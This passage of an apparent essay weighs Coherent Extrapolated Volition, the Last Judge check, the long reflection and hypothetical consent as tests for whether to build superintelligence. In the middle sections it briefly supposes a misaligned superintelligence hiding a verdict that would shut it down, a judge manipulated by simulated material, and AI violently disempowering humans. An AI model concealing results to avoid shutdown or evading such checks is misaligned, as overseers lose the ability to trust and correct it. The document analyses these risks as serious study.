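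The two versions also treat a failure to find agreement differently. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. The Arbital entry argues that if a procedure finds no agreement anywhere, even on whether people want machines to kill them, it probably misrepresents what people want, and its builders should think again. That is reasonable for an obvious case like killing, but builders who blame their method for every failure to find agreement could never discover that no agreement exists. The entry does warn them against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose flaws they couldn't see.

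The most practical change is the warning that CEV is unsuitable for anyone's first advanced AI. A system following CEV would act on its own with no fixed end to its work, so it would be harder to make safe than one with a limited job. Its goal is also self-referential, because people's wishes determine how the system should interpret those wishes. Even a phrase like "know more" involves value judgements, so the builders might first need an AI that could reliably tell what they meant.

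Arbital instead recommends starting with a "Task AGI", a more limited system built for a specific job, such as removing the immediate danger posed by other AI projects. Everyone would already have agreed to try CEV next.

### Whether there is a shared will to find

Yudkowsky had reasons to expect extrapolation to bring people closer together. Some disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning. Others come from impulses that would matter less if people were more as they wished to be, or from choices they would not want counted. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. But hatreds cancel out only if they have different targets, and those of two large groups that both despise the same small one would add up too.

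Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that CEV is the clearest expression of a mistaken picture of society. In that picture, people share a hidden goal and disagree only because they misunderstand it or one another. The researchers think that people differ over basic values in ways that no argument will remove, and that societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures and customs for managing conflict.

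They borrow a distinction from the political philosopher Michael Walzer between "thick" moralities, which are full of one culture's rules, and a "thin" morality that all cultures could share. In Walzer's view, people learn a whole thick morality at once rather than starting with a thin core and adding their culture's rules to it, and breaking a purely local rule can feel as wrong to them as breaking one that every culture has. Extrapolating each person's volition might therefore refine their different moralities without bringing them much closer together.

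Leibo and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment from the CEV paper, in which unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers ask what advice they would give an atheist who was building a superintelligence. Leibo and colleagues read it as showing the two sides discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition. But in Yudkowsky's telling, the two sides agree only that the builder should extrapolate the volition of all humanity, and the programmers still expect humanity to end up embracing Islam.

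Arbital compares such an agreement to that of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same method for measuring it. The comparison shows why people with opposing views might agree to CEV before anyone knows the result. But an electron has a mass whichever physicist is right, while the critics doubt that humanity has a shared volition to measure, so the comparison doesn't answer their objection.

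Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the disputed assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…*. Under this axiom, people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They prefer to work without the axiom, partly because many disagreements seem to survive more education, information and time to think. They also fear that anyone who is sure of convergence will dismiss people whose values differ as irrational, and may end up coercing them.

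Their evidence comes from people with ordinary amounts of education, while CEV involves much larger changes, so it can't show that extrapolated people would still disagree. It does remove the easiest argument for convergence, which is that people already converge as they learn more. Yudkowsky also assumed less agreement than the axiom requires. He thought it "quite unlikely" that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory, and wanted only enough agreement to act on.

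Surveys show that people now disagree widely. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite estimates that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe children need physical punishment to be brought up properly, and that 67 countries still criminalise same-sex relations. They also report that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. Better information might therefore narrow some disagreements. It is less clear that better information would change many minds about homosexuality, because that dispute often concerns religious authority.

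But Kazeev and Phan would object to CEV even if everyone converged, because it is "volitional all the way down". If idealised humanity approved of lying to people for their own good, a system following CEV would lie to them. Kazeev and Phan would rather hold AI to fixed standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, whatever people want. Yudkowsky had anticipated such proposals and distrusted anyone's ability to choose the standards, including his own. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

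### What is left if CEV acts only on agreement

Defenders of CEV can accept much of this criticism and reply that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, extrapolated people all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would prevent the paperclip outcome and let them choose their own toppings. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from CEV and would prefer to decide the rest of their future themselves.

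Some agreement probably exists. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want individuals and communities to decide for themselves what a good life is. But they also cite research across several countries that found common patterns in what makes people flourish, such as the importance of social connection, along with trade-offs that vary with circumstances.

Leibo and colleagues argue that even preventing AI from killing everyone is controversial, but the dispute they describe is mainly over whether to spend money and effort on that danger now or on something else, such as caring for the sick. A superintelligence that was already running could stop a machine that turns everything into paperclips without taking resources from hospitals. In 2025 they added that many cultures put sacred values above survival. But someone who would die to defend a shrine has no reason to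 want a machine to turn the shrine and its worshippers into paperclips. Protection against AI killing everyone therefore still seems likely to have broad approval, unless some people want everyone dead.

People who agree on a goal can still disagree about the means. Leibo and colleagues point out that preventing extinction sounds uncontroversial until people ask which sacrifices are acceptable and which parts of human life they must preserve. Suppose almost everyone wants to prevent an engineered plague, but the AI could do so only by inspecting every laboratory, making a vaccine compulsory or monitoring private messages. If it waited for agreement on one of these, the plague might spread. It could instead weigh everyone's strong wish to avoid the plague against weaker objections to the mildest method, and act on the result, but it would then be overruling the objectors.

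Ageing is a harder case, and Yudkowsky names it as a background rule of life that he would like to change. Suppose 85 percent of extrapolated people want a treatment that stops it and 15 percent don't. If the minority care only about their own bodies, the AI can offer the treatment to everyone else. But some of them may object to living in a world where hardly anyone dies, because they expect the old to hold on to power for centuries. A commenter on Arbital's entry says more generally that many people have preferences about the world as well as their own lives, and that these preferences conflict. The AI goes against somebody's strong wishes whether it offers the treatment or withholds it. If it leaves the question open, people keep dying of old age, which the majority wanted to prevent.

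A bargain might help where people disagree. The minority might accept the treatment in return for limits on how long anyone can hold office. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how humanity might reach a very good future, argues that partial moral agreement combined with trade is a more likely route than widespread agreement. An AI that arranged such bargains would have much more to do than one that acted only on shared wishes, but it would need rules about what each side could demand.

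The promise to act only on agreement may also be temporary, because Yudkowsky had second thoughts about compromise. He suggested that the AI might be able to write its successor if it were 99 percent confident that 78 to 82 percent of people would agree on a proposition. If that proposition were a new set of rules that let the majority decide disputed questions, the remaining fifth or so of humanity would lose the protection of the original rules.

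## Can extrapolated volition decide whether to build?

All these difficulties with CEV arise once somebody has a machine that can run it. If CEV were a condition for building that machine, people would need its result before the machine existed, and Yudkowsky never designed CEV to be used that way.

### The circularity problem

Suppose governments agree that nobody may build superintelligence unless humanity's extrapolated volition favours it. To apply this rule, somebody must extrapolate the volitions of billions of people. If only a superintelligence can do this, somebody would have to build one to find out whether building one is allowed.

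The rule is consistent, because humanity's extrapolated volition might favour building even if nobody could discover this. But governments that followed the rule strictly would never learn that the condition had been met, so in practice the rule would permanently ban building, even if every extrapolated person on Earth wanted to build.

Yudkowsky addressed a related circularity in CEV, where people's wishes determine how the system should extrapolate those wishes. He wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," so he wanted a starting procedure that could find its own replacement. This approach assumes a machine that can run the starting procedure, so it doesn't help a government decide whether to allow that machine.

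The circularity depends on three assumptions: the verdict must come before the machine is built, a machine must produce the verdict, and an estimate isn't good enough. Dropping any one of them offers a way to avoid the circularity.

### Building first and asking afterwards

Developers could build the system, have it extrapolate humanity's volition before doing anything else, and let it shut down if the verdict was no. CEV already includes such a shutdown option, and Yudkowsky's Last Judge would add a human check. Arbital suggests that if the judge, a volunteer, says stop, the programmers should learn only that. To guarantee this, the judge's room might contain explosives that go off if the judge says stop.

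The secrecy makes it harder for the programmers to overrule a result that shocks them, as the year 2000 would have shocked Americans of 1800. But Arbital warns that if nobody looked at the result, an unnoticed error might turn the world into paperclips. A judge with only two possible answers is a compromise between these dangers. However, a simulated future could contain material that manipulates anyone who sees it, including the judge.

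Yudkowsky wrote that until the final launch somebody can always refuse, "and humanity will be no worse off than before". This way out depends on that claim, which is doubtful. It assumes that the machine stays contained and reports honestly while it waits. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have good reason to hide a verdict that led to its own shutdown. The developers have therefore taken much of the risk they needed permission to take before the judge reviews the result. Even an honest verdict against building would not restore the earlier situation, because the team would now know how to build a superintelligence and its rivals might soon find out.

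The judge also decides only whether the predicted future is tolerable. A person might find it tolerable and still think that humanity would have preferred never to make the machine. Arbital describes another check that is closer to the decision to build. The system would extrapolate the volitions of the project's contributors to determine how they would vote on the plan produced by everyone's CEV. If they rejected it, and also rejected a fallback that left out anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if given the power, the AI would shut down. Arbital argues that if the contributors would regret having built the system, "fairness doesn't oblige us to run it". That seems right, but this check leaves the final decision to the builders, who are a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

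Thomas Cederborg, whose criticism prompted Yudkowsky's 2023 note about hostile minorities, argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that such a judge does not remove the need to choose a good alignment target. His judge is an extrapolated version of a person rather than an ordinary volunteer. The off switch might fail. Reckless people who could find no fault in their chosen target might remove it. Sensible people might disable it after it had blocked several launches, because they thought it was broken and feared a rival was about to launch something worse.

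The case of the sensible people is the most worrying for a test of whether to build. Repeated refusals could mean that the switch is faulty or that the judge is right, and a team in a race has a strong motive to blame the switch. If developers treat every refusal as a malfunction, the test can't stop them.

Cederborg then imagines a judge that never malfunctions and still approves a disaster. The designers try to extrapolate a team member called Steve. Because they are wrong about what kind of thing a human mind is, they instead extrapolate something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The resulting mind understands exactly what has happened and dislikes the alignment target. But it also knows that it doesn't come from a human, so it is too uncomfortable to veto a human project and approves the launch. Steve doesn't object because he hasn't noticed the flaw in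 the target, and the AI doesn't object because the flawed target is its goal.

The story is contrived, and Cederborg doesn't estimate how likely anything similar is. He only needs to show that the judge doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and he doesn't oppose having a judge. He compares the judge to a seat belt, which makes a driver less safe only if the driver thinks it prevents all harm. He adds that brakes can help a driver reach a place where something worse than a crash happens. Similarly, a judge who catches technical faults makes developers more likely to achieve their chosen goal, which is harmful if the goal is bad. An ordinary human judge would avoid Steve's problem but would understand less of what they were approving.

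### Reflecting before building

People could instead do the extrapolating themselves, by learning more and thinking for longer before they built anything. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity works out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible on a cosmic scale. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill supports this by pointing out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious. MacAskill thinks that we are probably making mistakes as bad as Aristotle's.

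MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity lasts a billion years, those 10,000 years would be the same share of its existence as seven hours of an 80-year life. Other suggested lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years, which MacAskill mentioned elsewhere, according to the online entry *Long reflection*.

Neither Ord nor MacAskill meant the reflection to come before advanced AI. In Ord's book, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice*, humanity must first bring the risk of destroying itself under control, and Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten over the next century. MacAskill expects the people who reflect to have "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". He would like AI systems to offer them moral arguments while people keep the final judgement. Reflecting before deciding whether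 to build would therefore remove some of the help he was counting on.

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues, however, that people can't safely leave the reflection until after superintelligence. If the system's values are fixed, its makers must settle the moral questions before building it. If its owners can change its values, there is time to reflect, but the first people to get hold of it could use it to take over the world. According to the essay, some design might avoid both problems, but it is a long way off.

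Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that humanity would have to make many of the big decisions before the reflection could start. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and whether to have one is a question people would want to reflect on. He also expects the reflection to collapse. A group that acted before it ended could gain an enormous advantage, and the more likely people think this is, the less reason they have to wait. Stopping such groups might take an authoritarian state.

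The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, fears that the reflection would never end, because people would get used to a static world of debate and come to think of it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, criticises the hope that wise descendants will sort everything out. He argues that if careful and modest people are in charge, the world has already avoided most of the bad futures, and that the danger comes from worlds in which such people lose control, where a plan to reflect would not help.

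One reply is that AI could make the reflection much shorter. *For A Deep Reflection* notes that Ord never meant his idea as an exact plan, and agrees that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years. It proposes a "Deep Reflection" in which AI does more thinking in a few years than people could do in a millennium. In Stocker's extreme version, the reflection might take days, because by the estimates he uses, a planet-sized computer could perform a million times as many mental operations in one second as all humans have performed in history. But somebody would have to build that computer first, and the Deep Reflection also relies on superintelligence, so both proposals require building advanced AI before the reflection can decide whether to build it.

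Much of this criticism applies to very long reflections about everything of value. Whether to build superintelligence in the next few years is a much smaller question, and people could study it for a decade without a world government or a permanent freeze. A decade might not be enough for everyone, though. Ana, who would accept the risk after six months of study, would come to regret it only after decades of reflection. But she would be long dead by the end of a reflection lasting 10,000 years, so it would reveal what some four hundred generations of descendants had come to want rather than her own extrapolated volition.

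### Estimating the verdict

An approximate verdict may be enough, because a test for whether to build has to produce only a yes or a no, whereas CEV has to guide everything a superintelligence does. Yudkowsky thought that crude models of people might correctly predict some of what CEV would find. He also expected a whole population's wishes to be easier to predict than one person's, much as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which.

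One possible proxy for extrapolated volition is a group of citizens who study and discuss the question before answering. Another is an AI system, well short of superintelligence, that predicts what people would think if they were better informed. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want to measure the "will of humanity" with tools for large-scale discussion, which AI could improve. They define this will as every person's considered preferences among all possible futures, represented as a table with a row for each person. They admit that the definition is "at best, an approximation of some perhaps unknowable ideal", and they leave open how to combine the rows into one decision.

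How reliable a proxy has to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that building when the true verdict is no would be 19 times as bad as waiting when the true verdict is yes. If *p* is the probability that the true verdict is yes, the expected harm of building is 19 × (1 − *p*) and the expected harm of waiting is *p*. These are equal when *p* is 19/20, so building requires at least 95 percent confidence that the true verdict is yes.

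Someone with no idea what humanity would want might start at even odds. Suppose a proxy is right 80 percent of the time, whichever the true verdict is. It is then four times as likely to give a yes when the true verdict is yes as when it is no, so a yes raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A yes from a second, independent proxy raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent, just short of the standard. A third raises them to 64 to 1, or more than 98 percent.

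Three proxies that all indicated yes would be enough, but even if the true verdict were yes, this would happen only about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The test would therefore wrongly delay building in nearly half of such cases. If one of the three indicated no, the probability of yes would fall back to 80 percent. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began by giving yes a 20 percent chance would reach only 94 percent after all three proxies indicated yes.

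### When the proxies share a mistake

Multiplying the odds is legitimate only if the proxies make their mistakes independently. Three copies of the same AI model would always agree, so their agreement would be no more evidence than a single answer. Proxies that look different can also share a source of error. For instance, a citizens' panel might read briefings by the same experts whose writings trained the AI model.

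Suppose that in one case out of ten, a shared mistake leads every proxy to the wrong answer. In the other nine, each proxy is right about 89 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each is still right 80 percent of the time overall, so anyone who tested them one at a time would notice no difference. Starting from even odds, the probability that the true verdict is yes becomes:

| Proxies that all give a yes | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake in one case out of ten |
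|---|---|---|
| One | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Two | 94 percent | 86 percent |
| Three | 98 percent | 86 percent |

When the proxies share a mistake, adding a third does not improve accuracy. Even a majority vote of a thousand such proxies would be right only about 90 percent of the time, because in one case out of ten they would all be wrong.

Ana's town is an example of a shared mistake of this kind. After studying the evidence, 95 of its 100 residents would accept building, but after long reflection only 40 would favour it. A citizens' panel, an AI model that predicts such panels and a survey of well-informed residents could all correctly report overwhelming approval. All three would be wrong as estimates of extrapolated volition because they estimate residents' informed opinion rather than what they would favour after long reflection.

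It is also hard to see how anyone could establish that a proxy is right 80 percent of the time, because nobody has a record of humanity's true extrapolated verdicts to check it against. People could test shorter-term predictions by asking an AI model what a group would conclude after six months of study, and then having the group study for six months. Success would be some evidence that the model could predict people's views after fifty years, but weak evidence, because the later changes in their views might be of a different kind.

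### If waiting costs more

Few people would agree on the figure of 19. If wrongly building is *k* times as bad as wrongly waiting, the confidence needed to build is *k*/(*k* + 1). If it is four times as bad, the confidence needed is 80 percent, which a single yes from an 80 percent proxy just meets. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50 percent is enough.

Someone who thinks mainly of the people who will die during a delay might consider wrongly waiting nine times as bad as wrongly building. They would need only 10 percent confidence that the true verdict is yes in order to build. If they started from even odds, a no from one proxy would still leave a 20 percent chance of a yes, so they would build. A second independent no would lower the chance to about 6 percent, and they would wait.

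The ratio depends partly on what waiting involves. If people will reconsider the question next year, wrongly waiting causes a year's delay, whereas wrongly building may be permanent, which favours a high ratio. If a ban would probably never end, or a less careful developer would build in the meantime, waiting does more harm and the ratio should be lower.

It also depends on values. An 80-year-old and her granddaughter might agree on every forecast and still disagree about how bad a ten-year delay would be. The extrapolation was partly meant to discover how humanity would weigh those losses on reflection, so whoever picks the ratio has already answered part of the question.

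### Halting without agreeing on whose values

The ban Yudkowsky and Soares want doesn't depend on solving any of these problems or on agreement about values. On the page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the question "aligned to whom?" moot for now because developers can't reliably give an AI any particular goal. They still favour CEV, extrapolated from all living humans, as an eventual target, but they think it would be foolish to let debates about it delay a ban.

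They also think the debate does harm. They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", and think that arguing about what to do with it encourages people to see it as a prize for whoever builds it first, which gives everyone a reason to race.

If they are right about the danger, the circularity hardly matters for the decision whether to build now, because nobody needs a superintelligence to work out that people would want to stay alive. This argument for a halt is much less persuasive to someone who thinks the chance of disaster is already small enough for informed people to accept.

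Cederborg worries about a later stage, when developers can reliably make an AI pursue a chosen target but choose a terrible one. He wants work on targets to start now, because nobody knows how long it will take or how much time a pause would provide. Governments could halt development while philosophers did that work, so his position is compatible with a ban, but not with treating work on targets as a distraction.

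The choice of target would matter again once governments considered lifting the ban. A voter in a small country might accept a 1 percent risk of disaster from a superintelligence that served everyone, but refuse the same risk from one that served a foreign government. She would need to know which of the two it would serve before she could decide whether she wanted it built.

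## Informed acceptance and consent

That voter might find a 1 percent risk tolerable even if she would rather nobody built superintelligence. A test of informed acceptance would count her as a yes, because it requires only that people would find building it acceptable if they were fully informed. Applying the test means imagining people with full information but the same characters and values, so it needs much less extrapolation than CEV.

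### Accepting a risk without choosing it

Ines, an invented voter, has studied the evidence. She believes that building superintelligence now would carry a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, and that fifteen years of safety research would cut this to 1 percent. She is young and healthy, so she would choose to wait, but she would tolerate a risk of up to 5 percent for the expected cures. If her government decided to build now, she would be disappointed, but she would accept the risk and would not think the government had wronged her.

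Ines prefers waiting, but both options meet her minimum standard. A population might find building now, building later and never building all acceptable. The test would then show that building now was permissible, but somebody would still have to choose among the three.

People can also prefer an option without accepting it, as a robbery victim would rather lose his wallet than his life. Someone might prefer that her own country build superintelligence before a hostile one does, yet find both outcomes intolerable. A poll that offered only those two options would count her as a supporter of building.

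Ines finds the risk tolerable, but she could still refuse consent if asked, perhaps in the hope of getting the safer option.

*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) quotes a different standard, proposed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". Ines's neighbour Karl doesn't accept the plan because he would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk. His refusal may be unreasonable, since a limit that strict would also rule out ambulances. Conversely, someone used to having her wishes ignored may put up with a risk that she has good grounds to reject.

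Scanlon's standard also lets a single reasonable objection defeat a rule, while unreasonable objections can't defeat it no matter how many people raise them. Applying the standard to the decision to build advanced AI would mean examining a general rule, such as one that lets companies expose everyone to a risk of death for the sake of shared benefits.

### Why a hypothetical contract does not bind

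The best-known argument against treating hypothetical acceptance as permission comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *The Original Position* (1973), he criticised John Rawls, who defended principles of justice on the ground that self-interested people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or convictions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". By the same reasoning, even if researchers could show that 95 percent of people would accept building advanced AI if fully informed, a developer wouldn't have those people's permission.

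In one of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to the suggestion before the game, but he never did, so no agreement binds him. His opponent can still argue that abandoning the hand is fair. Dworkin thinks this is the real argument, and that the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to it.

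In another example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

The reason someone would have agreed also matters. The poker player might have accepted a rule only because he badly wanted to play and his opponent insisted on it, in which case his acceptance is no evidence that the rule is fair. Similarly, someone without decent medical care might accept a high risk from superintelligence because nothing else offers her a cure, so her acceptance would partly reflect how little she has now.

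Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out a related objection. Suppose developers are permitted to build advanced AI because people would accept it, and people would accept it because it offers cures at a tolerable risk. Then developers are permitted to build it because of the cures and the tolerable risk. People's hypothetical acceptance seems to add nothing to the justification, though it might still be useful evidence that the risk is tolerable.

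Enoch thinks this objection fails in some cases. He compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. One would agree to it if she were awake, while the other is a Christian Scientist who would refuse on religious grounds. Survival could be equally good for both, yet there is a moral difference between treating one and treating the other. The doctor needs to know only that the first patient would agree, not whether she would do so because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper.

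Two populations might face the same odds and stand to gain the same cures from advanced AI, but one might refuse it because its religion forbids handing human affairs to a machine. A forecast of what each would accept would show this difference, which a list of harms and benefits might miss.

### What hypothetical acceptance can justify

Stark's reply to Dworkin separates justifying a rule from forcing people to follow it. She concedes that hypothetical consent can't make a rule enforceable. If a man weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay that much, he has no right to the money. But she thinks hypothetical consent can show that a political principle is legitimate, which is a separate matter from whether anyone has to obey it. Canada's government, for example, can be legitimate even though an American at home doesn't have to obey Canadian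 law.

According to *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* (Fox, 2014), social contract theorists since Dworkin have focused on justifying principles and avoided the question of how those principles bind people.

On this view, informed acceptance would show that a developer could justify the project to each person who would accept it, with reasons that person would find good enough. This matters because a developer whose plan most informed people would reject lacks that defence. But building superintelligence does more than propose a principle. It puts everybody at risk, including people who object and have nowhere else to go. This is closer to taking the $25 than to showing that the weeding was worth it, so Stark's distinction gives a developer little justification for going ahead on hypothetical acceptance alone.

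### When people can answer for themselves

Dworkin does allow hypothetical consent to count in one kind of case. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think that he would agree to a transfusion. This hypothetical consent helps to justify the treatment even if the man later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and he condemns the doctor. He lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time.

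Enoch explains such cases by separating two reasons to respect a person's autonomy. One is that people should be able to live by their own deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation. The other is that some decisions belong to them, which he calls sovereignty. In his example, his daughter keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. This doesn't threaten his deepest commitments, which don't include salt. But the decision is his, and once he insists, it doesn't matter that he would have chosen otherwise under other conditions. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, but it can't replace a person's actual decision when that person is available to make it.

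Most living people, like the father, are conscious and able to answer. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* compares building advanced AI without asking them to drugging a short-sighted man in an alley and performing laser surgery on his eyes. Even if the operation succeeds, the surgeon has wronged him by taking away his choice.

A defender of hypothetical acceptance could reply that people can answer but don't yet know enough to give an informed answer. Enoch also describes such a case, in which you are about to step onto an unstable bridge and a bystander who doesn't speak your language holds you back while you protest. This may be permissible, because you would agree if you knew the bridge was unstable.

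But the bystander is protecting you from a danger, whereas a developer would be creating one. The bystander also no longer has that excuse once an interpreter arrives, and people can explain the risks of superintelligence before anyone builds it. Deaths from disease in the meantime are a strong reason to explain the risks quickly, but a much weaker reason to skip the explanation.

The medical analogy therefore shows that predicting acceptance can't replace asking. It is a much weaker objection to making informed acceptance one of several conditions for building. A surgeon who realises that a patient consented only because he misunderstood the operation should not go ahead. A government could likewise refuse to allow superintelligence if it had good evidence that informed people would reject it, even if a referendum had approved it. If the evidence showed that they would accept it, the government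 would still have to ask them. Prediction would have to replace asking only for people who can't answer, such as young children and people with advanced dementia.

The salt example fits the decision to build superintelligence less well because the father decides only about his own dinner. If Ines could stop superintelligence by refusing, she would also be deciding for a dying patient who wants it. Respecting everyone's sovereignty in this way would give each person a veto, which creates another dilemma.

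### Whether using AI counts as consent

Some people think the public has already agreed. *Objection 1* (2024) calls this a common claim, summarises it as "Our use is our consent", and notes that ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. This would be tacit consent, which Stark distinguishes from hypothetical consent. A person consents tacitly when their conduct, such as accepting a benefit, counts in that context as a sign of agreement. Tacit consent is a kind of actual consent, so Dworkin's argument doesn't apply to it.

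*Objection 1* answers that consent has to be informed, and that agreement resulting from ignorance or coercion doesn't count. But even a well-informed user has agreed to very little. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, points out that consent has "a subject, scope and duration". If you lend someone your car for one errand, you haven't agreed to other trips. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot to write a grocery list hasn't agreed to a future system that could take control of the world.

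Tacit consent also requires a way to decline. Passengers who board a bus agree to pay the fare, and anyone who doesn't want to pay can stay off. People can't opt out of the risk from superintelligence this way, because someone who gives up chatbots or has never owned a computer is exposed to the same risk as someone who uses a chatbot all day.

Heavy use shows that people value the AI systems they have, which is at most some evidence of what they would accept in return for better ones. A parent could rely on a chatbot every evening and still want AI development to stop at current systems.

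Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying, who have the most to gain, whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families. The answers could well differ. A patient might accept the risk for himself but refuse to impose it on his daughter.

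### What "fully informed" means when experts disagree

Informing people is harder because experts disagree about the odds. Yudkowsky expects a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone, including the patients it was supposed to save. The writer Matthew Barnett thinks that for people alive today, the benefits of faster progress significantly outweigh the risk of AI violently taking power from humans (*Consider granting AIs freedom*, 2024, and the discussion below it).

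Ines assumed a risk of 4 percent. Suppose she learns instead that half the experts put the risk of building now at 1 percent and the other half at 16 percent. Her limit is still 5 percent. An organiser who wanted her informed verdict could give her the range, combine the estimates into one figure, or try to work out what she would say if she knew the truth.

Giving her the range lets her judge the arguments for herself and shows her that the experts disagree, which she ought to know. But two people with the same limit could react differently to the same range, because one goes by the middle and the other by the worst case. The range also depends on who counts as an expert. Adding one researcher who says 99 percent would widen it greatly, even if nobody else changed their mind. The organiser would need to tell her how many experts hold each view and why.

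A single pooled estimate is easier to compare with her limit, but there is more than one way to calculate it, and whoever chooses the method can decide her verdict. The ordinary average of 1 and 16 percent is 8.5 percent, so Ines would refuse. Another common method multiplies the odds together and takes the square root. The odds are 1 to 99 and 16 to 84, or about 0.010 and 0.190, and the result is about 0.044, a probability of 4.2 percent, so Ines would accept.

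| What the organiser tells Ines | Her verdict with a 5 percent limit |
|---|---|
| Estimates range from 1 to 16 percent | Depends on whom she believes and how cautious she is |
| The ordinary average is 8.5 percent | Refuses |
| The average based on odds is 4.2 percent | Accepts |
| The true risk, if it is 1 percent | Accepts |
| The true risk, if it is 16 percent | Refuses |

"The truth" could mean the true risk or the actual outcome. Dworkin draws a similar distinction about betting on a horse. In one sense, it is in your interest to back the horse that offers the best odds given what you know before the race, even if it loses. In another, it is in your interest to back the horse that will win, however silly the bet looks beforehand. If fully informed people knew how superintelligence would turn out, they would have no risk left to accept. Nearly everyone would say no if it was going to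 kill them, and many more would say yes if it was going to cure them. Nobody could apply that test in advance, and we would learn more from it about the technology than about how much risk people will take.

Telling people the true risk without the outcome avoids this problem, but nobody knows the true risk. If Ines thinks each group of experts is equally likely to be right, there is a 50 percent chance that she would accept if she knew which group was right. That gives her a reason to want a delay if more research could settle the dispute.

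People who have to answer now can use only current evidence. The fairest method is probably to give them the range of risk estimates with the arguments behind it, along with pooled figures from more than one formula. Their answers would also need an expiry date. Dworkin notes that before a race it might be in your interest to sell a ticket on an outsider for twice what you paid, but that it would not be fair for someone to take it from you at that price when the horse is about to win. If Ines accepted a 4 percent risk and new evidence then raised the estimate to 16 percent, somebody would have to ask her again.

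### A panel of one hundred people

In June 2025 Barnett discussed these questions with Ryan Greenblatt in the comments under Barnett's essay, which argues for giving some AIs legal freedoms. Greenblatt, who works on methods for controlling AI systems that may have goals of their own, thought a substantial risk of violent disempowerment could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it in exchange for the benefits of AI. He doubted that they had consented.

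Barnett replied that consent makes sense for individuals in specific circumstances but becomes less coherent for a whole society. He asked whether society had consented to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and said he preferred to weigh costs and benefits. A good argument supports this view. Consent is a power people have over their own affairs, so one person's consent can't override another's refusal, and a society has no single will that could consent or refuse. If changing the world without everyone's permission were always wrong, the Industrial Revolution would have been wrong too, and few people who live with its results believe that.

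His examples are less persuasive as a reason not to ask. Farming spread over thousands of years, and there was no moment when anyone could have put it to a vote, whereas a few companies could decide to build superintelligence on a particular day. Asking may also cause less delay this time. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, who is otherwise wary of comparing AI development to aggression, points out that slowing earlier technologies by 10 percent could have delayed them by a lifetime. A modest slowdown in AI would delay it by months or years.

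The day after Barnett's remark, Greenblatt suggested a thought experiment that doesn't depend on collective consent. A hundred people, chosen at random from literate English speakers to keep things simple, would spend several months reading and talking to experts. They would then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment was worth taking for faster AI, and whether speeding up AI worldwide was a good idea. Greenblatt asked Barnett what he expected them to conclude, and whether he would change his mind if they strongly disagreed with him. Greenblatt suspected Barnett would not, because Barnett relied on his own best guess about the preferences people reveal through their behaviour.

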